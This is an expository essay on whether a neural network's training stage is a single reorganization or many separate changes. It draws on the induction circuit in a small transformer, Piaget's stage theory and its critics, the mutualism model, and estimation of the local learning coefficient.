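# Whether a Training Stage Is One Reorganization of a Neural Network or Many Separate Changes

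## The question and the example used to answer it

To train a neural network, a program feeds it examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes. When researchers plot some measure of the whole network against training time, they often find periods that differ from those before and after, and they call these periods stages.

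A training stage may consist of several separate changes, even though its single name suggests one event. A network has many parts, each with its own weights, and a curve for the whole network cannot show which parts changed. Suppose such a curve climbs between step 8,500 and step 17,000 of training and is flat before and after. It would look the same whether the network reorganized as a whole, with each part changing because others did, or several parts changed separately at about the same time for unrelated reasons.

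If a training stage is one reorganization, a researcher can watch one part and learn something about the rest, and interfering with one part should disturb the others. If it is a cluster of separate changes, each part needs its own measurement. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, write that anyone monitoring how capabilities grow in large models needs to know both when and where a mechanism forms. A curve for the whole network can show only when it forms.

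### What a transformer is made of

The networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it gives a probability to each token that could come next. The loss measures how poor these predictions are. It is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, so higher probabilities for the right tokens make the loss lower. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of texts and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. At intervals the training program saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. Researchers study development largely by measuring the same thing at successive checkpoints.

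A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. The parts of each layer read these lists, compute something from them and add the results back in. The next layer then does the same with the updated lists. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and Ji and colleagues compare it to a "shared workspace". A part in a late layer can use what a part in an early layer added.

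Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head scores the current and earlier positions and copies information mostly from those with high scores, which it is said to "attend" to. Most transformers also contain MLPs, small networks that work on one position at a time. Pythia-1B, the openly released language model that Ji and colleagues studied, has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

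To find out what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its output, often with zeros, and measuring how much the predictions change. A large change shows that the model depends on the component. A small change is harder to interpret because several components may share a role, and Ji and colleagues point out that removing any one of them can then fail to reveal that role. Ablation also tests only what a checkpoint uses. At the end of training, it can show that one head relies on another, but not that the first head learned its job because of the other. Testing that requires intervening during training.

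### The induction circuit

The standard example of heads working together is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. For example, a model with a small vocabulary might represent the name "Dursley" as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name first appears in a story, the model has little basis for predicting "urs" after "D". The second time, two heads in different layers can retrieve "urs" from earlier in the text.

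A previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the token just before it. At the position of "urs", it records in the residual stream that the preceding token was "D". When "D" appears again later in the text, an induction head in the later layer matches it against these records, attends to the position of "urs", and raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a study of the circuit in a simplified artificial task, states that the induction heads must be in a later layer than the previous-token heads because they use those heads' output. Actual circuits can be more complicated than the textbook version. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces one in which information flows mainly through an MLP, although an induction circuit does not need one.

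The circuit gives the model a form of in-context learning, the ability to predict better late in a text by using what came earlier. It is also useful for studying training stages because its parts sit in different layers, researchers can score each part separately, and researchers agree that one kind of part needs the other to work. It is less clear whether the parts also need each other to form.

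### A small model with five stages

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a language model small enough for someone to examine every attention head. This "attention-only" model has two layers with eight heads each, no MLPs, and about 3 million weights. They chose this design because earlier researchers had found induction heads in it. They trained the model for 50,000 steps, with 100 stretches of text per step, on roughly 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They saved a checkpoint every ten steps, and most of the analysis used the checkpoints from every hundredth step.

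A head is usually labeled by its layer and number, both counted from 0, so 0:4 is head 4 of the first layer. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), which studies the same network, lists 0:1 and 0:4 as the network's previous-token heads and 1:6 and 1:7 as its induction heads.

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC) rather than the loss. The LLC measures how complex the network's current solution is. It is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, and high when most such changes increase it. They estimated the LLC at successive checkpoints, smoothed the resulting curve, and placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. They looked for plateaus because of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in which an idealized learner stays near one solution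 for a while and then, as data accumulate, moves rather suddenly to another with lower loss and higher complexity. A plateau would correspond to a period near one solution. Ordinary training is not Bayesian learning, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the parallel as an analogy and call the stages "approximate".

| Stage | Steps | Change in LLC | Change in test loss | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
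| LM1 | 0–900 | +26.4 | −2.33 | Which token tends to follow which (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | +22.5 | −1.22 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | −0.18 | Previous-token heads take shape |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | +8.62 | −0.40 | Induction heads form; in-context learning appears |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | +1.77 | −0.34 | No significant change found |

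The last column uses measurements separate from the LLC, so it serves as a check on the boundaries. These measurements support the first boundary. The model's predictions come closest to bigram statistics around step 900. Deleting information about each token's position makes almost no difference to the loss up to that point, but raises it afterwards. Predictions of common three- and four-token sequences then improve sharply during LM2. In LM4, the two induction heads begin to attend back to earlier occurrences of the current token, and the loss at the 500th token of a text falls relative to the loss at the 50th.

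LM3 is a weaker case. It is the only stage in which the LLC falls, and it has the smallest changes in both LLC and loss. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may contribute to the fall, but they leave the question open. LM5 is odder. It takes up two thirds of training, and the loss drops nearly as much as in LM4, yet they found no significant accompanying change in structure or behaviour. They acknowledge that their measures may have missed something.

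The induction circuit also develops across three stages, starting in LM2, which is described in terms of a different change. In LM2, the future induction heads start to "compose" with the future previous-token heads, which means that the induction heads' weights begin to read the part of the residual stream that the previous-token heads write to. In the embryology paper, Wang and colleagues find that this composition rises gradually from about step 2,000, with a change of slope near step 8,500. The scores of the two previous-token heads rise through LM3 and LM4.

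The stage boundaries depend on several choices, which Hoogland and colleagues list: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether one takes the slope against training time or its logarithm, and how close to zero a slope must be to count as flat. Once these are fixed, a program finds the stages without further judgment. Five training runs with different starting weights and data order all showed LM1 to LM4, though LM5 broke up further in three of them. This is decent evidence that the early boundaries are not an accident of one run. A one-layer model gives more reason for caution. It too comes closest to bigram statistics and starts to use position at step 900, but its LLC curve has an additional plateau before that, so the same change in behaviour marks the end of its second stage rather than its first.

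### What later work has done with the stages

Research on this model has kept the division into stages LM1 to LM5. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, plot individual heads against a background of these stages and widen the description of LM2 to "multigrams", token sequences that may have gaps. The embryology paper picks its checkpoints by the same stages. These studies share several authors with the original and take the boundaries as given, so they show that the scheme is useful but don't test it again. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) keeps the broader idea from singular learning theory that training moves through stages, and uses it to predict that a training example's influence peaks at the transitions.

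Studies of other models divide training differently. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) sorts the training of Pythia and OLMo3 models into three stages, according to how far the models' internal representations of words have settled. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models of about a billion parameters and found two transitions where earlier accounts had one. The induction circuit forms at a different time from attention sinks, which are positions that attract attention whatever they contain. The stages LM1 to LM5 describe one small network and its close relatives. Hoogland and colleagues present them as a case study and expect that models with other architectures or data may develop differently.

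### Four explanations for changes that share a stage

Suppose separate measurements show two components changing within one stage. This can happen in at least four ways, and the induction circuit can illustrate all of them.

The components may be coupled, so that improvement in one speeds up improvement in the other. An induction head needs the information that a previous-token head writes. Training also adjusts an early head partly according to how later heads use its output, so a slightly better induction head causes training to improve the previous-token head more strongly. If the components are coupled, their changes should begin close together and accelerate together. If one is late in a training run, the other should be late too, and blocking either during training should slow or stop the other.

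A chain is one-way coupling. Hoogland and colleagues think that previous-token heads may already help with common token sequences in LM2 before any induction head exists. A previous-token head could therefore form for that reason alone, and then make an induction head useful. In a chain, the changes should occur in the same order in every run, usually with a delay between them. Blocking the previous-token head should prevent or delay the induction head, while blocking the induction head should have little effect on when the previous-token head forms.

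The changes could also share a cause outside the components. In many training runs, the first candidate is the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far the weights move at each step and so can speed up or slow down every change at once. Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model without a schedule, which rules out this explanation for their model but leaves the data as a possible cause. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used a language model of the same size and changed how much certain tokens counted in training. Depending on the change, the induction circuit formed sooner, later or not at all. This shows that the data can affect the whole circuit, but not whether they act on each head directly or on one head and, through it, on the others. If a common cause is the only link between the changes, altering that cause should shift them together, and blocking one component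 should not affect when the others change.

Finally, the changes may coincide by chance. Each component then changes on its own schedule, and the gaps between the changes, perhaps even their order, should vary from run to run. Because the stages are so unequal in length, two changes placed at random among the 50,000 steps would land in the same stage about 48% of the time, nearly always in LM5. Sharing a stage is therefore weak evidence that changes are related until one has worked out how often unrelated changes would do the same.

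| Explanation | Timing | When someone blocks one component during training |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling | Changes start and speed up together; delays are shared | The others slow down or stop, whichever one is blocked |
| Chain | Same order in every run, often with a lag | Later changes fail or come late; earlier ones proceed |
| Common cause | Changes follow the outside factor | The others stay on schedule |
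| Coincidence | Gaps and order vary between runs | The others stay on schedule |

Timing alone often cannot show whether a training stage is one reorganization or many separate changes. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, the first-layer heads become previous-token heads and the second-layer heads become induction heads at the same time, around step 200, as the loss drops. In the model of Hoogland and colleagues, the previous-token heads form before the induction heads. The same circuit can evidently form all at once or in sequence. Simultaneous formation is consistent with coupling, a common cause, or a chain of changes too fast for the checkpoints to resolve. Blocking a component distinguishes most of these possibilities, but telling a common cause from coincidence requires varying the suspected cause or comparing many runs.

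All components train on the same loss, so blocking any of them changes the updates that the others receive. Saying that the others still develop "on schedule" can therefore only mean that they are little affected. Blocking can also miss a real dependence if another component can substitute for the blocked one. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 are both available as previous-token heads, so blocking one may have no visible effect on the induction heads.

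Changes within one stage can also be related in several of these ways at once. During LM2 the model starts to use position, learns common three- and four-token sequences, and forms the first connections of the induction circuit. Learning the sequences requires information about position, so those two changes look like a chain. No similar argument links the early connections of the induction circuit to either of the other changes, and they may fall in LM2 only because the LLC curve has one plateau at step 900 and the next at step 6,500.

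## Choosing a criterion: Piaget's structured whole and its tests

Developmental psychologists faced the same problem with children decades before transformers existed. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided the development of children's thinking into stages and held that the abilities in each stage belong together because a single organization underlies them. Other psychologists spent years testing this claim, and many of their disputes arose because they interpreted it differently. The same confusion can spoil a test of a training stage.

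Piaget usually described three or four stages, though Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*, finds five or six in a few of Piaget's works. In the four-stage version, infants in the sensorimotor stage know objects by acting on them. Preoperational children, from about age two, use words and images, but appearances easily mislead them. Concrete-operational children, from about seven, reason logically about things they can see or handle. Formal-operational children, from about eleven, can also reason about hypotheses.

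### Five criteria for a stage

Piaget and his collaborator Bärbel Inhelder explained what should count as a stage at a series of international meetings in the mid-1950s. Inhelder and James Tanner, who studied physical growth, edited the proceedings, titled *Discussions on Child Development*. Piaget held that real stages are not "subjective cuts" a researcher makes in a continuous process. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, drew five criteria from these and related texts and found problems with all of them. The journal printed more than two dozen replies alongside his article.

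| Criterion | What Piaget meant | Brainerd's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant sequence | Abilities of an earlier stage always come before those of a later one, though the ages may vary | Definitions often guarantee the order, as when multiplication means repeated addition |
| Structure | One total structure covers the abilities of the stage | The structure may describe the tasks and not the children |
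| Integration | The structures of each stage become part of the next | This predicts nothing beyond a sequence |
| Consolidation | Each stage completes earlier developments and prepares later ones | It is unclear what this predicts |
| Equilibration | Each stage is a temporary balance, and later balances are more stable | This predicts spurts, but development looked smooth |

Only the structure criterion bears on whether a stage is a single reorganization, because it concerns how the abilities within a stage relate to each other. Sequence and integration concern how one stage relates to the next, and equilibration concerns the pace of change. Piaget called what unites the abilities within a stage a *structure d'ensemble*, or structured whole. He and Inhelder wrote that it explains the "main behavior patterns" of a stage, so they meant it as more than a label.

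Piaget expected the structured whole to emerge by the end of a stage. In a passage that Uzgiris quotes in her reply to Brainerd, he distinguishes the period in which a stage forms from the balance it eventually reaches, and uses the term "whole structures" only for the balance. Someone looking for a structured whole should therefore examine the end of a stage, since its parts may still look unrelated in the middle.

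Brainerd thought equilibration was the only criterion that could supply real evidence. If children acquired the abilities of a stage in a burst, with quieter periods before and after, he would have inferred that a shared cause was driving them, such as hormones at puberty or the start of school. Hoogland and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their small language model, where the LLC climbs and then levels off. By Brainerd's reasoning, that is a good reason to look for a shared cause. But starting school can speed up reading and arithmetic together without either skill depending on the other.

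Brainerd saw no such bursts in the data on children. Parker replied that most of the data could not have shown them. Researchers had usually tested different children at each age and averaged the results. If each child improves suddenly but at a different age, the average still rises smoothly. The same thing happens when someone averages several training runs whose transitions fall at different steps.

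### One system of operations behind several tasks

Piaget worked out the structured whole in most detail for the concrete-operational stage. Three kinds of task are central to it. In a conservation task, the experimenter shows a child two equal balls of clay, rolls one into a sausage, and asks whether both still contain the same amount. In a classification task, the experimenter might show the child a box of wooden beads, most brown and a few white, and ask whether there are more brown beads or more wooden beads. In a seriation task, the child puts sticks in order of length.

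Younger children tend to fail all three. They say the sausage has more clay because it is longer, or that there are more brown beads than wooden ones. They may sort the sticks into pairs but fail to order the whole set.

Piaget thought these children lacked operations, which are actions a person can carry out and undo in thought. A child with operations can imagine rolling the sausage back into a ball, or notice that the clay lost in thickness what it gained in length. With the beads, the child can mentally combine brown and white into "wooden" and separate them again, and so can compare a part with the whole. With the sticks, the child can read the same relation in both directions, and so can see that a stick is longer than one neighbour and shorter than the other.

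He wrote these operations down as an algebra called a grouping. For the beads, let A be the brown beads, A′ the white ones, B all the wooden beads, and B′ beads made of anything else. The grouping then has these rules:

- Two classes combine into a larger one: A + A′ = B.
- One can undo the combination: B − A′ = A.
- The order in which one combines separate classes does not matter: (A + A′) + B′ = A + (A′ + B′).
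- Taking a class away from itself leaves nothing: A − A = 0.
- Adding a class to itself changes nothing: A + A = A.

The last rule makes a grouping different from ordinary arithmetic, and from what mathematicians call a group, because moving the brackets can change the result. In a grouping, (A + A) − A is 0 but A + (A − A) is A, whereas in arithmetic both are A. Piaget therefore had to restrict which combinations the rules allow.

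There are eight groupings for classes and relations among separate objects, and Winstanley notes that Piaget added eight corresponding ones for space and time. The sixteen groupings differ in detail but all share reversibility, which is why Piaget expected tasks with such different materials to belong to one stage.

The idea also connects behaviour that otherwise seems unrelated. Olson, replying to Brainerd, describes children who had to make an X out of checkers and would not let the centre checker belong to both diagonals. Other children, building a staircase that went up and then down, placed two top blocks side by side, one for each direction. In Piaget's scheme, both groups fail because they cannot yet treat one thing as belonging to two relations at once, which is also why the younger children fail with the beads and sticks.

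Success on a task is weaker evidence for the structure than it seems, because a child can succeed without using it. In an example from Scandura's reply to Brainerd, a row of sticks stands in order of length, with the uneven ends behind a screen, and the child must place a new stick by asking how it compares with one stick at a time. A child who understands that "longer than" carries over from stick to stick can skip most of the comparisons. Another child can start at the short end and ask about every stick in turn until the new one fits. Both place the stick correctly, but the second child has not shown that understanding.

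### The clay ball and horizontal décalage

The most serious difficulty for the structured whole came from Piaget's own research with Inhelder. After rolling the clay into a sausage, the experimenter can ask whether there is still as much clay, whether it still weighs the same, or whether it would still raise the water in a glass to the same level. Children typically answer correctly about the amount of clay at seven or eight, about weight at nine or ten, and about volume at eleven or twelve.

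The same reasoning seems to work each time: nobody added or removed any clay, and you could roll it back into a ball. Yet children take about four years to extend this reasoning from amount to volume, roughly as long as the concrete-operational stage itself. Piaget called this kind of delay a horizontal décalage, from the French for a gap or shift.

Critics thought this undid the claim. If one structure produces the reasoning, a child who has it should be able to use it on weight as soon as on amount. Brainerd listed other abilities in the stage that appear too early, such as ordering objects by size, and some that arrive only at the age for formal operations, such as comparing a class with the larger class that contains it. Different kinds of conservation also appear at different ages, with number and length early and area very late. Kinsbourne, in a reply that defends Piaget, reports that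 children could conserve the number of objects in a set of three before a set of five, and a set of five before a set of seven, and that they did so sooner with candy than with tokens.

Piaget explained this in 1968 by saying that some objects "resist" the structure more than others. Winstanley finds this unsatisfactory because it does not explain how they resist. Later writers suggested that the materials differ in complexity, so a child has more to work out about weight or volume before applying the same reasoning. That is plausible, but it weakens the theory's predictions. Markman, replying to Brainerd, points out that there was no rule for telling a décalage from a failure of the theory. Whenever two abilities appeared at different times, a defender could say that one of the materials was more resistant.

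Some of the gaps may also come from the choice of task. Karmiloff-Smith cites research by Bovet and colleagues that found one form of volume conservation at about eight, the same age as weight conservation. An earlier Genevan study had found that another form of weight conservation comes much later, at about the level of the later form of volume conservation. So the familiar order of amount, weight and volume partly depends on which version of each ability a researcher tests. This makes the décalage harder to interpret, but it does not show that the whole stage arrives at one age.

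### Three readings of the claim

The claim that the abilities of a stage form a whole can mean at least three things. It can mean that the abilities appear at the same time (the synchrony reading). It can mean that they depend on one another, so that progress in one helps or holds back the rest (the coupling reading). Or it can mean that they have the same logical organization, regardless of when each appears (the shared-form reading).

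These claims are independent. Conservation of amount and conservation of weight share a form, but children acquire them at different times. Coupled abilities can also appear far apart in time and have little form in common. Markman suggests, for instance, that counting lets children discover that a row of objects keeps its number when someone spreads it out. If she is right, counting contributes to conservation of number, but the two need not appear together or follow the same logic.

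Most of the argument over Piaget concerned synchrony, the requirement that the abilities of a stage appear together. Flavell, who called it concurrence in a 1971 paper on the properties of stages, concluded that these abilities may often emerge in a regular order instead. According to Berndt's reply to Brainerd, Flavell suggested that the theory could drop the requirement, while other psychologists kept it and looked for fairer tests. Pinard and Laurendeau (1969) proposed holding the material constant. Clay and water may make different demands, but the groupings should still appear together when a child applies them to the same material. Wohlwill (1973) described several patterns that a stage might follow. Abilities might develop together throughout, start out separately and converge, or promote one another's development.

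Later defenders of Piaget went further and argued that he had never claimed synchrony. Michael Chapman's *Constructive Evolution* (1988) made this case, as did Lourenço and Machado's *In Defense of Piaget's Theory* (1996). On their account, a structured whole is a unity of form. The concept is used to classify kinds of reasoning, as a biologist classifies animals by their anatomy, and not to predict when a child will succeed on a particular task. Horizontal décalage then does not count against the theory, because two tasks can have the same form and still differ in difficulty.

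This is a fair reading of much of what Piaget wrote about logic, but it does not fit everything his Geneva group proposed. According to Brainerd, Inhelder suggested in 1956 that concrete-operational behaviour is absent before five or six, that children then acquire it rapidly, and that nearly all of it is present by eight. The evidence went against this claim about timing.

Berndt argues that a theorist who gives up synchrony needs other evidence that a stage describes a child's thinking in general. Without that evidence, saying that a child conserves amount because she is in the concrete-operational stage adds nothing to the observation that she conserves amount.

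Shared form cannot easily provide that evidence, because an abstract form is easy to find. Brainerd shows this with a structure that Piaget assigned to adolescence. In one problem, a snail moves along a board while the board moves across a table, and each can move in either direction. There are four possible changes: leave everything alone, reverse the snail, reverse the board, or reverse both. Reversing the snail and then the board is the same as reversing both, and reversing anything twice is the same as leaving it alone. Piaget reported that children solve the problem only in adolescence, and he considered this four-part system characteristic of formal operations.

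But the same system fits any situation with two things that can each be in two states. Brainerd applies it to two rows of counters, each of which the experimenter can lengthen or shorten. This is the standard test for conservation of number, which children pass years earlier. Berndt answers that a child can pass that test without the whole system, just by seeing that the longer row could be shortened again. He is probably right about the child, but his answer supports the wider point that a task can be described with a structure that the person solving it doesn't use.

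Piaget made a similar distinction when he wrote about infants. Mounoud, in *Les concepts d'équilibration et de structure chez Piaget*, explains that a newborn searching for the breast acts as though objects continue to exist when out of reach. Piaget held that at this age such permanence exists only from the observer's point of view, not yet for the baby. When we find a shared form at any age, or in a network, we likewise need to check whether it exists only from the observer's point of view.

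### What tests on children found

The usual test of synchrony was to give several tasks to children of different ages and see whether the scores correlated. Fischer's reply to Brainerd shows why this is inadequate. Fischer, Roberts and Corbitt scored about 60 children between two and seven on a sequence of classification skills, and found that the scores correlated at 0.88 with shoe size. Most correlations that psychologists had offered as evidence of synchrony were much lower.

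Age produces this result. If classification and shoe size each correlate at 0.94 with age and have no other connection, they will correlate with each other at 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88. Training steps have the same effect in a network. Almost any two quantities that rise during training will correlate across checkpoints, so a high correlation between two heads' curves is very little evidence of a further connection until the common trend is removed. Fischer reports that synchrony was rare under stricter tests. It did occur in the same project, where children mastered one classification task at virtually the same time as a simpler task that it contained.

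Cross-cultural research allowed a different test. If one structure determines when all concrete-operational abilities develop, a group of children who are ahead on one set of tasks should be ahead on the others. Dasen (1975), whose results Winstanley summarizes, compared Inuit children, Australian Aboriginal children and Ebrié children from Ivory Coast. The Inuit and Aboriginal children, from hunting and gathering communities, acquired spatial concepts sooner. The Ebrié children, from a settled farming community that stored and traded food, acquired conservation sooner, though this result was less clear.

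No single timetable for the stage can produce that pattern. Each set of abilities apparently depends on how much use a child has for it. Conservation and spatial reasoning could still help each other a little, but Dasen's results show that any coupling between them is too weak to make them develop together. The equivalent experiment on a network would change the training data and test whether all the components of a stage shift together or only some of them do.

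There is better evidence for a common pattern in children's errors. Siegler, replying to Brainerd, notes that five-year-olds judge by a single feature across many tasks. They say the taller column of liquid has more in it, the longer row has more objects, the longer bar casts the longer shadow, and the heavier side of a balance will go down however far the weights are from the fulcrum. Children move on from this approach at roughly similar ages on different tasks. Siegler is unsure whether to call this a stage, but he thinks it needs an explanation. Synchrony may therefore be easier to find in children's general approach to problems than in their mastery of particular ones.

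Even a real coincidence in age can have several causes. In *Similarities Between Developmental Sequences at Different Age Periods*, a paper for a 1983 workshop, Mounoud argued that children begin to use a general ability to divide a whole into abstract parts at about six. He saw this ability in how they understand sentences, use simple tools, and split words into phonemes, the individual sounds that letters stand for.

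Six is also the age at which children in many countries start school. In the studies that Mounoud cites, 17% of six-year-olds could split words into phonemes after three months of school, and 37% after six months. Portuguese adults who had never learned to read did about as well as the children with three months of schooling, so age alone evidently does not produce the skill. Mounoud replies that the underlying ability may exist but go unused until a task such as reading requires it. That could be true, but reading lessons that teach the skill directly would explain the adults' results at least as easily. Schooling would then make several abilities improve at six without any general reorganization.

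### How a test can create or hide synchrony

All of these studies infer an ability from performance on a test, and no test is perfect. In his answer to the replies, Brainerd argues that this makes the order in which abilities appear almost impossible to establish. Suppose that a share P of children have an ability. Some children without it pass the test anyway, with probability f, and some who have it fail, with probability m. The share who pass is then

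P + (1 − P)f − Pm.

Two tests with different error rates can therefore show a gap where there is none, or hide one that exists. Some invented figures show how large the effect can be.

| Case | Have the ability | Pass without it (f) | Fail despite it (m) | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real gap, ability A | 50% | 20% | 5% | 57.5% |
| No real gap, ability B | 50% | 5% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Real gap, ability A | 60% | 5% | 30% | 44% |
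| Real gap, ability B | 40% | 10% | 5% | 44% |

The abilities in the first pair are equally common but appear 20 points apart, so a psychologist might report a décalage. Those in the second pair really differ by 20 points but appear equally common.

Researchers studying Piaget's stages faced this problem. The Genevan psychologists used strict tests that often required children to justify their answers, while many North American researchers accepted a correct judgment alone. Abilities from the same stage tended to appear in sequence on the easier tests, but the sequences were less visible on the stricter ones. Brainerd thought that children who had the abilities were failing the strict tests, while another psychologist, Larsen, thought that children who lacked them were passing the easier ones. Brainerd concluded that researchers might never be able to settle the question with data on children's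 performance, because the two kinds of error have opposite effects and nobody could measure them separately.

Networks are easier to work with in this respect. A researcher can return to the same checkpoint repeatedly, score a head in several ways, and remove it to see whether the score reflected anything the model uses. But the researcher still has to choose a cut-off. In his reply to Brainerd, Lipsitt remarks that a psychologist can turn subjects into "learners" by requiring 50% correct responses instead of 80%. Similarly, two heads that improve along different curves may seem to form together at one cut-off and thousands of steps apart at another.

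### Narrower structures and abilities that help each other

By the late 1970s, many developmental psychologists doubted that any single structure could cover a whole period of childhood. Flavell, replying to Brainerd, expected the field to give up such sweeping stages and look for steps within a single area of thinking. In a passage Klahr quotes from their 1976 book, he and Wallace write that an improvement from one period to the next could come from a "revolutionary reorganization" of the system or from the completion of many local changes. The same two explanations apply equally well to a network, and performance on the tasks is not enough to distinguish them.

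Two later accounts kept part of Piaget's idea but made the structures smaller. Fischer proposed that children build skills separately in each area, at different paces, but that at any age there is a limit on how complex a skill can become, even with training. He allowed that this limit might differ between areas, and thought the idea of a stage was justified to the extent that the limit was the same across them. Robbie Case also proposed a general limit, on how much a child can hold in mind, and combined it with structures that each cover one broad area, such as number, space or social life. On his account, abilities within an area should develop together, and the general limit is the common cause of any similarity in timing across areas.

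Both accounts suggest that a stage could fall between one reorganization and many separate changes. It might consist of a few clusters of closely linked changes, with the clusters largely unrelated to one another. An overall correlation would hide this, since strong links within clusters can raise the average even if there are no links between them.

Coupling can also produce a pattern that seems to come from a common cause. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have often explained this by a single general factor that contributes to every ability. Van der Maas and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, showed that the pattern can arise without such a factor. In their mutualism model, adapted from equations for species that benefit one another, each ability helps the others grow. For example, a larger vocabulary might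 make it easier to learn to reason, and better reasoning might make it easier to work out what new words mean.

The model gives each ability *i* a current level *x*ᵢ, a growth rate *a*ᵢ, and a limit *K*ᵢ that it would reach on its own. The number *M*ᵢⱼ is the help that ability *i* gets from ability *j*. The level then changes at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ,

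where the sum covers all the other abilities. The first part of the equation is growth that slows as the ability approaches its own limit. The second part is the help from other abilities.

Two abilities are enough to show what follows. Growth stops when *x*₁ = *K*₁ + *Mx*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *Mx*₁, if each helps the other by the same amount *M*. Solving these gives

*x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *MK*₂)/(1 − *M*²),

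and the same for *x*₂ with the limits exchanged. Each final level therefore depends on both limits. Suppose that the limits vary equally from person to person and have no relation to each other. The final levels will nevertheless correlate at 2*M*/(1 + *M*²), which is about 0.55 when *M* is 0.3. A statistical analysis of many such abilities would find a general factor, although the model contains nothing that corresponds to one.

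If the help goes only one way, as it may from previous-token heads to induction heads, the correlation falls to about 0.29 but does not disappear. Correlation alone therefore cannot distinguish mutual help from a chain or a common cause. To tell these explanations apart, researchers must hold back one ability and watch the others, as with attention heads, but here the intervention must not affect the general factor itself.

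In the mutualism model, one of two coupled abilities can grow much faster than the other and level off long before it. A failed test of synchrony is therefore less damaging to the structured whole than Piaget's critics assumed. It counts against a structure that switches on every ability at once, but not against abilities that support each other while developing at different speeds.

### Three questions for a network

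Each reading of Piaget's claim becomes a question that a researcher can put to a proposed training stage.

Synchrony requires that the components change closer together in time than they would if they were independent. Testing for this takes a null model, a calculation of how much agreement in timing would appear by chance. Without one, independent changes can look synchronized, because most components change a good deal during training and many change early.

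Components share a form if they come to do the same kind of work, regardless of when they develop. Shared form is useful for sorting components into kinds, but it is a poor criterion for the unity of a stage. The two previous-token heads in the model of Hoogland and colleagues share a form, but this does not make them parts of one reorganization, since each could have developed without the other. A previous-token head and an induction head do different work, but the circuit does not work without both.

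Coupling, in which a change in one component causes, enables or speeds up a change in another, comes closest to what structural coherence requires. Synchrony can suggest which components are coupled, but testing this requires blocking each one in turn during training, because a chain would show dependence in only one direction.

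## Measuring one head or layer at a time

Comparing when components change requires a measurement that works on all of them. An induction score is meaningful only for induction heads, but the LLC, which Hoogland and colleagues used to find the stages of their small language model, is not limited to one type of component. In their study of that model's attention heads, Wang and colleagues showed how to compute the LLC for any chosen part of a network, and called the result the refined local learning coefficient (rLLC).

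### The volume of nearby good solutions

The weights at a checkpoint are one point in a space that has a dimension for every weight. Suppose this point, *w*\*, is a local minimum, so that no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Now take all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at *w*\*, and let *V*(ε) be the volume they fill. The volume shrinks as ε does, and the LLC, written λ, describes how fast:

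*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1).

Here *c* is a constant, and *m* is a whole number that determines a smaller correction. When *m* is 1, as in the examples below, the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

| Loss above the minimum | Settings with loss below ε | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| *w*² | An interval of length 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| *w*⁴ | An interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| 0, whatever *w* is | The whole neighbourhood | 0 |
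| *u*² + *v*² | A disc of area πε | 1 |
| (*u* + *v*)² | A strip with width proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

In the last row, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the two weights count as one. If the loss rose quadratically in every direction, a network with *d* weights would have an LLC of *d*/2. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the regular models of classical statistics have this value, and that models such as neural networks often have a lower one.

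The LLC is also an amount of information. Rearranging the volume formula gives

λ = −lim log₂[*V*(ε/2)/*V*(ε)] as ε goes to 0.

Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, and it takes λ bits to pick out a region 2^λ times smaller. So λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that halve the remaining error. This is half a bit for a loss of *w*² and 20 bits for a head with a coefficient of 20. When a head's coefficient rises, its weights need more precise values, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the head holding more information.

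### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in three million dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use an estimator that Edmund Lau and others proposed in 2023. It draws random settings of the weights near the checkpoint and records how much the loss rises. The probability of drawing the setting *w* is proportional to

exp{−*nβ* ℓ(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²},

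where ℓ(*w*) is the average loss on *n* samples of text. The product *nβ* controls how strongly the draws favour low loss. The localization strength γ controls how strongly they favour weights close to the checkpoint. The estimate is then

λ̂ = *nβ* × [average of ℓ(*w*) over the draws − ℓ(*w*\*)].

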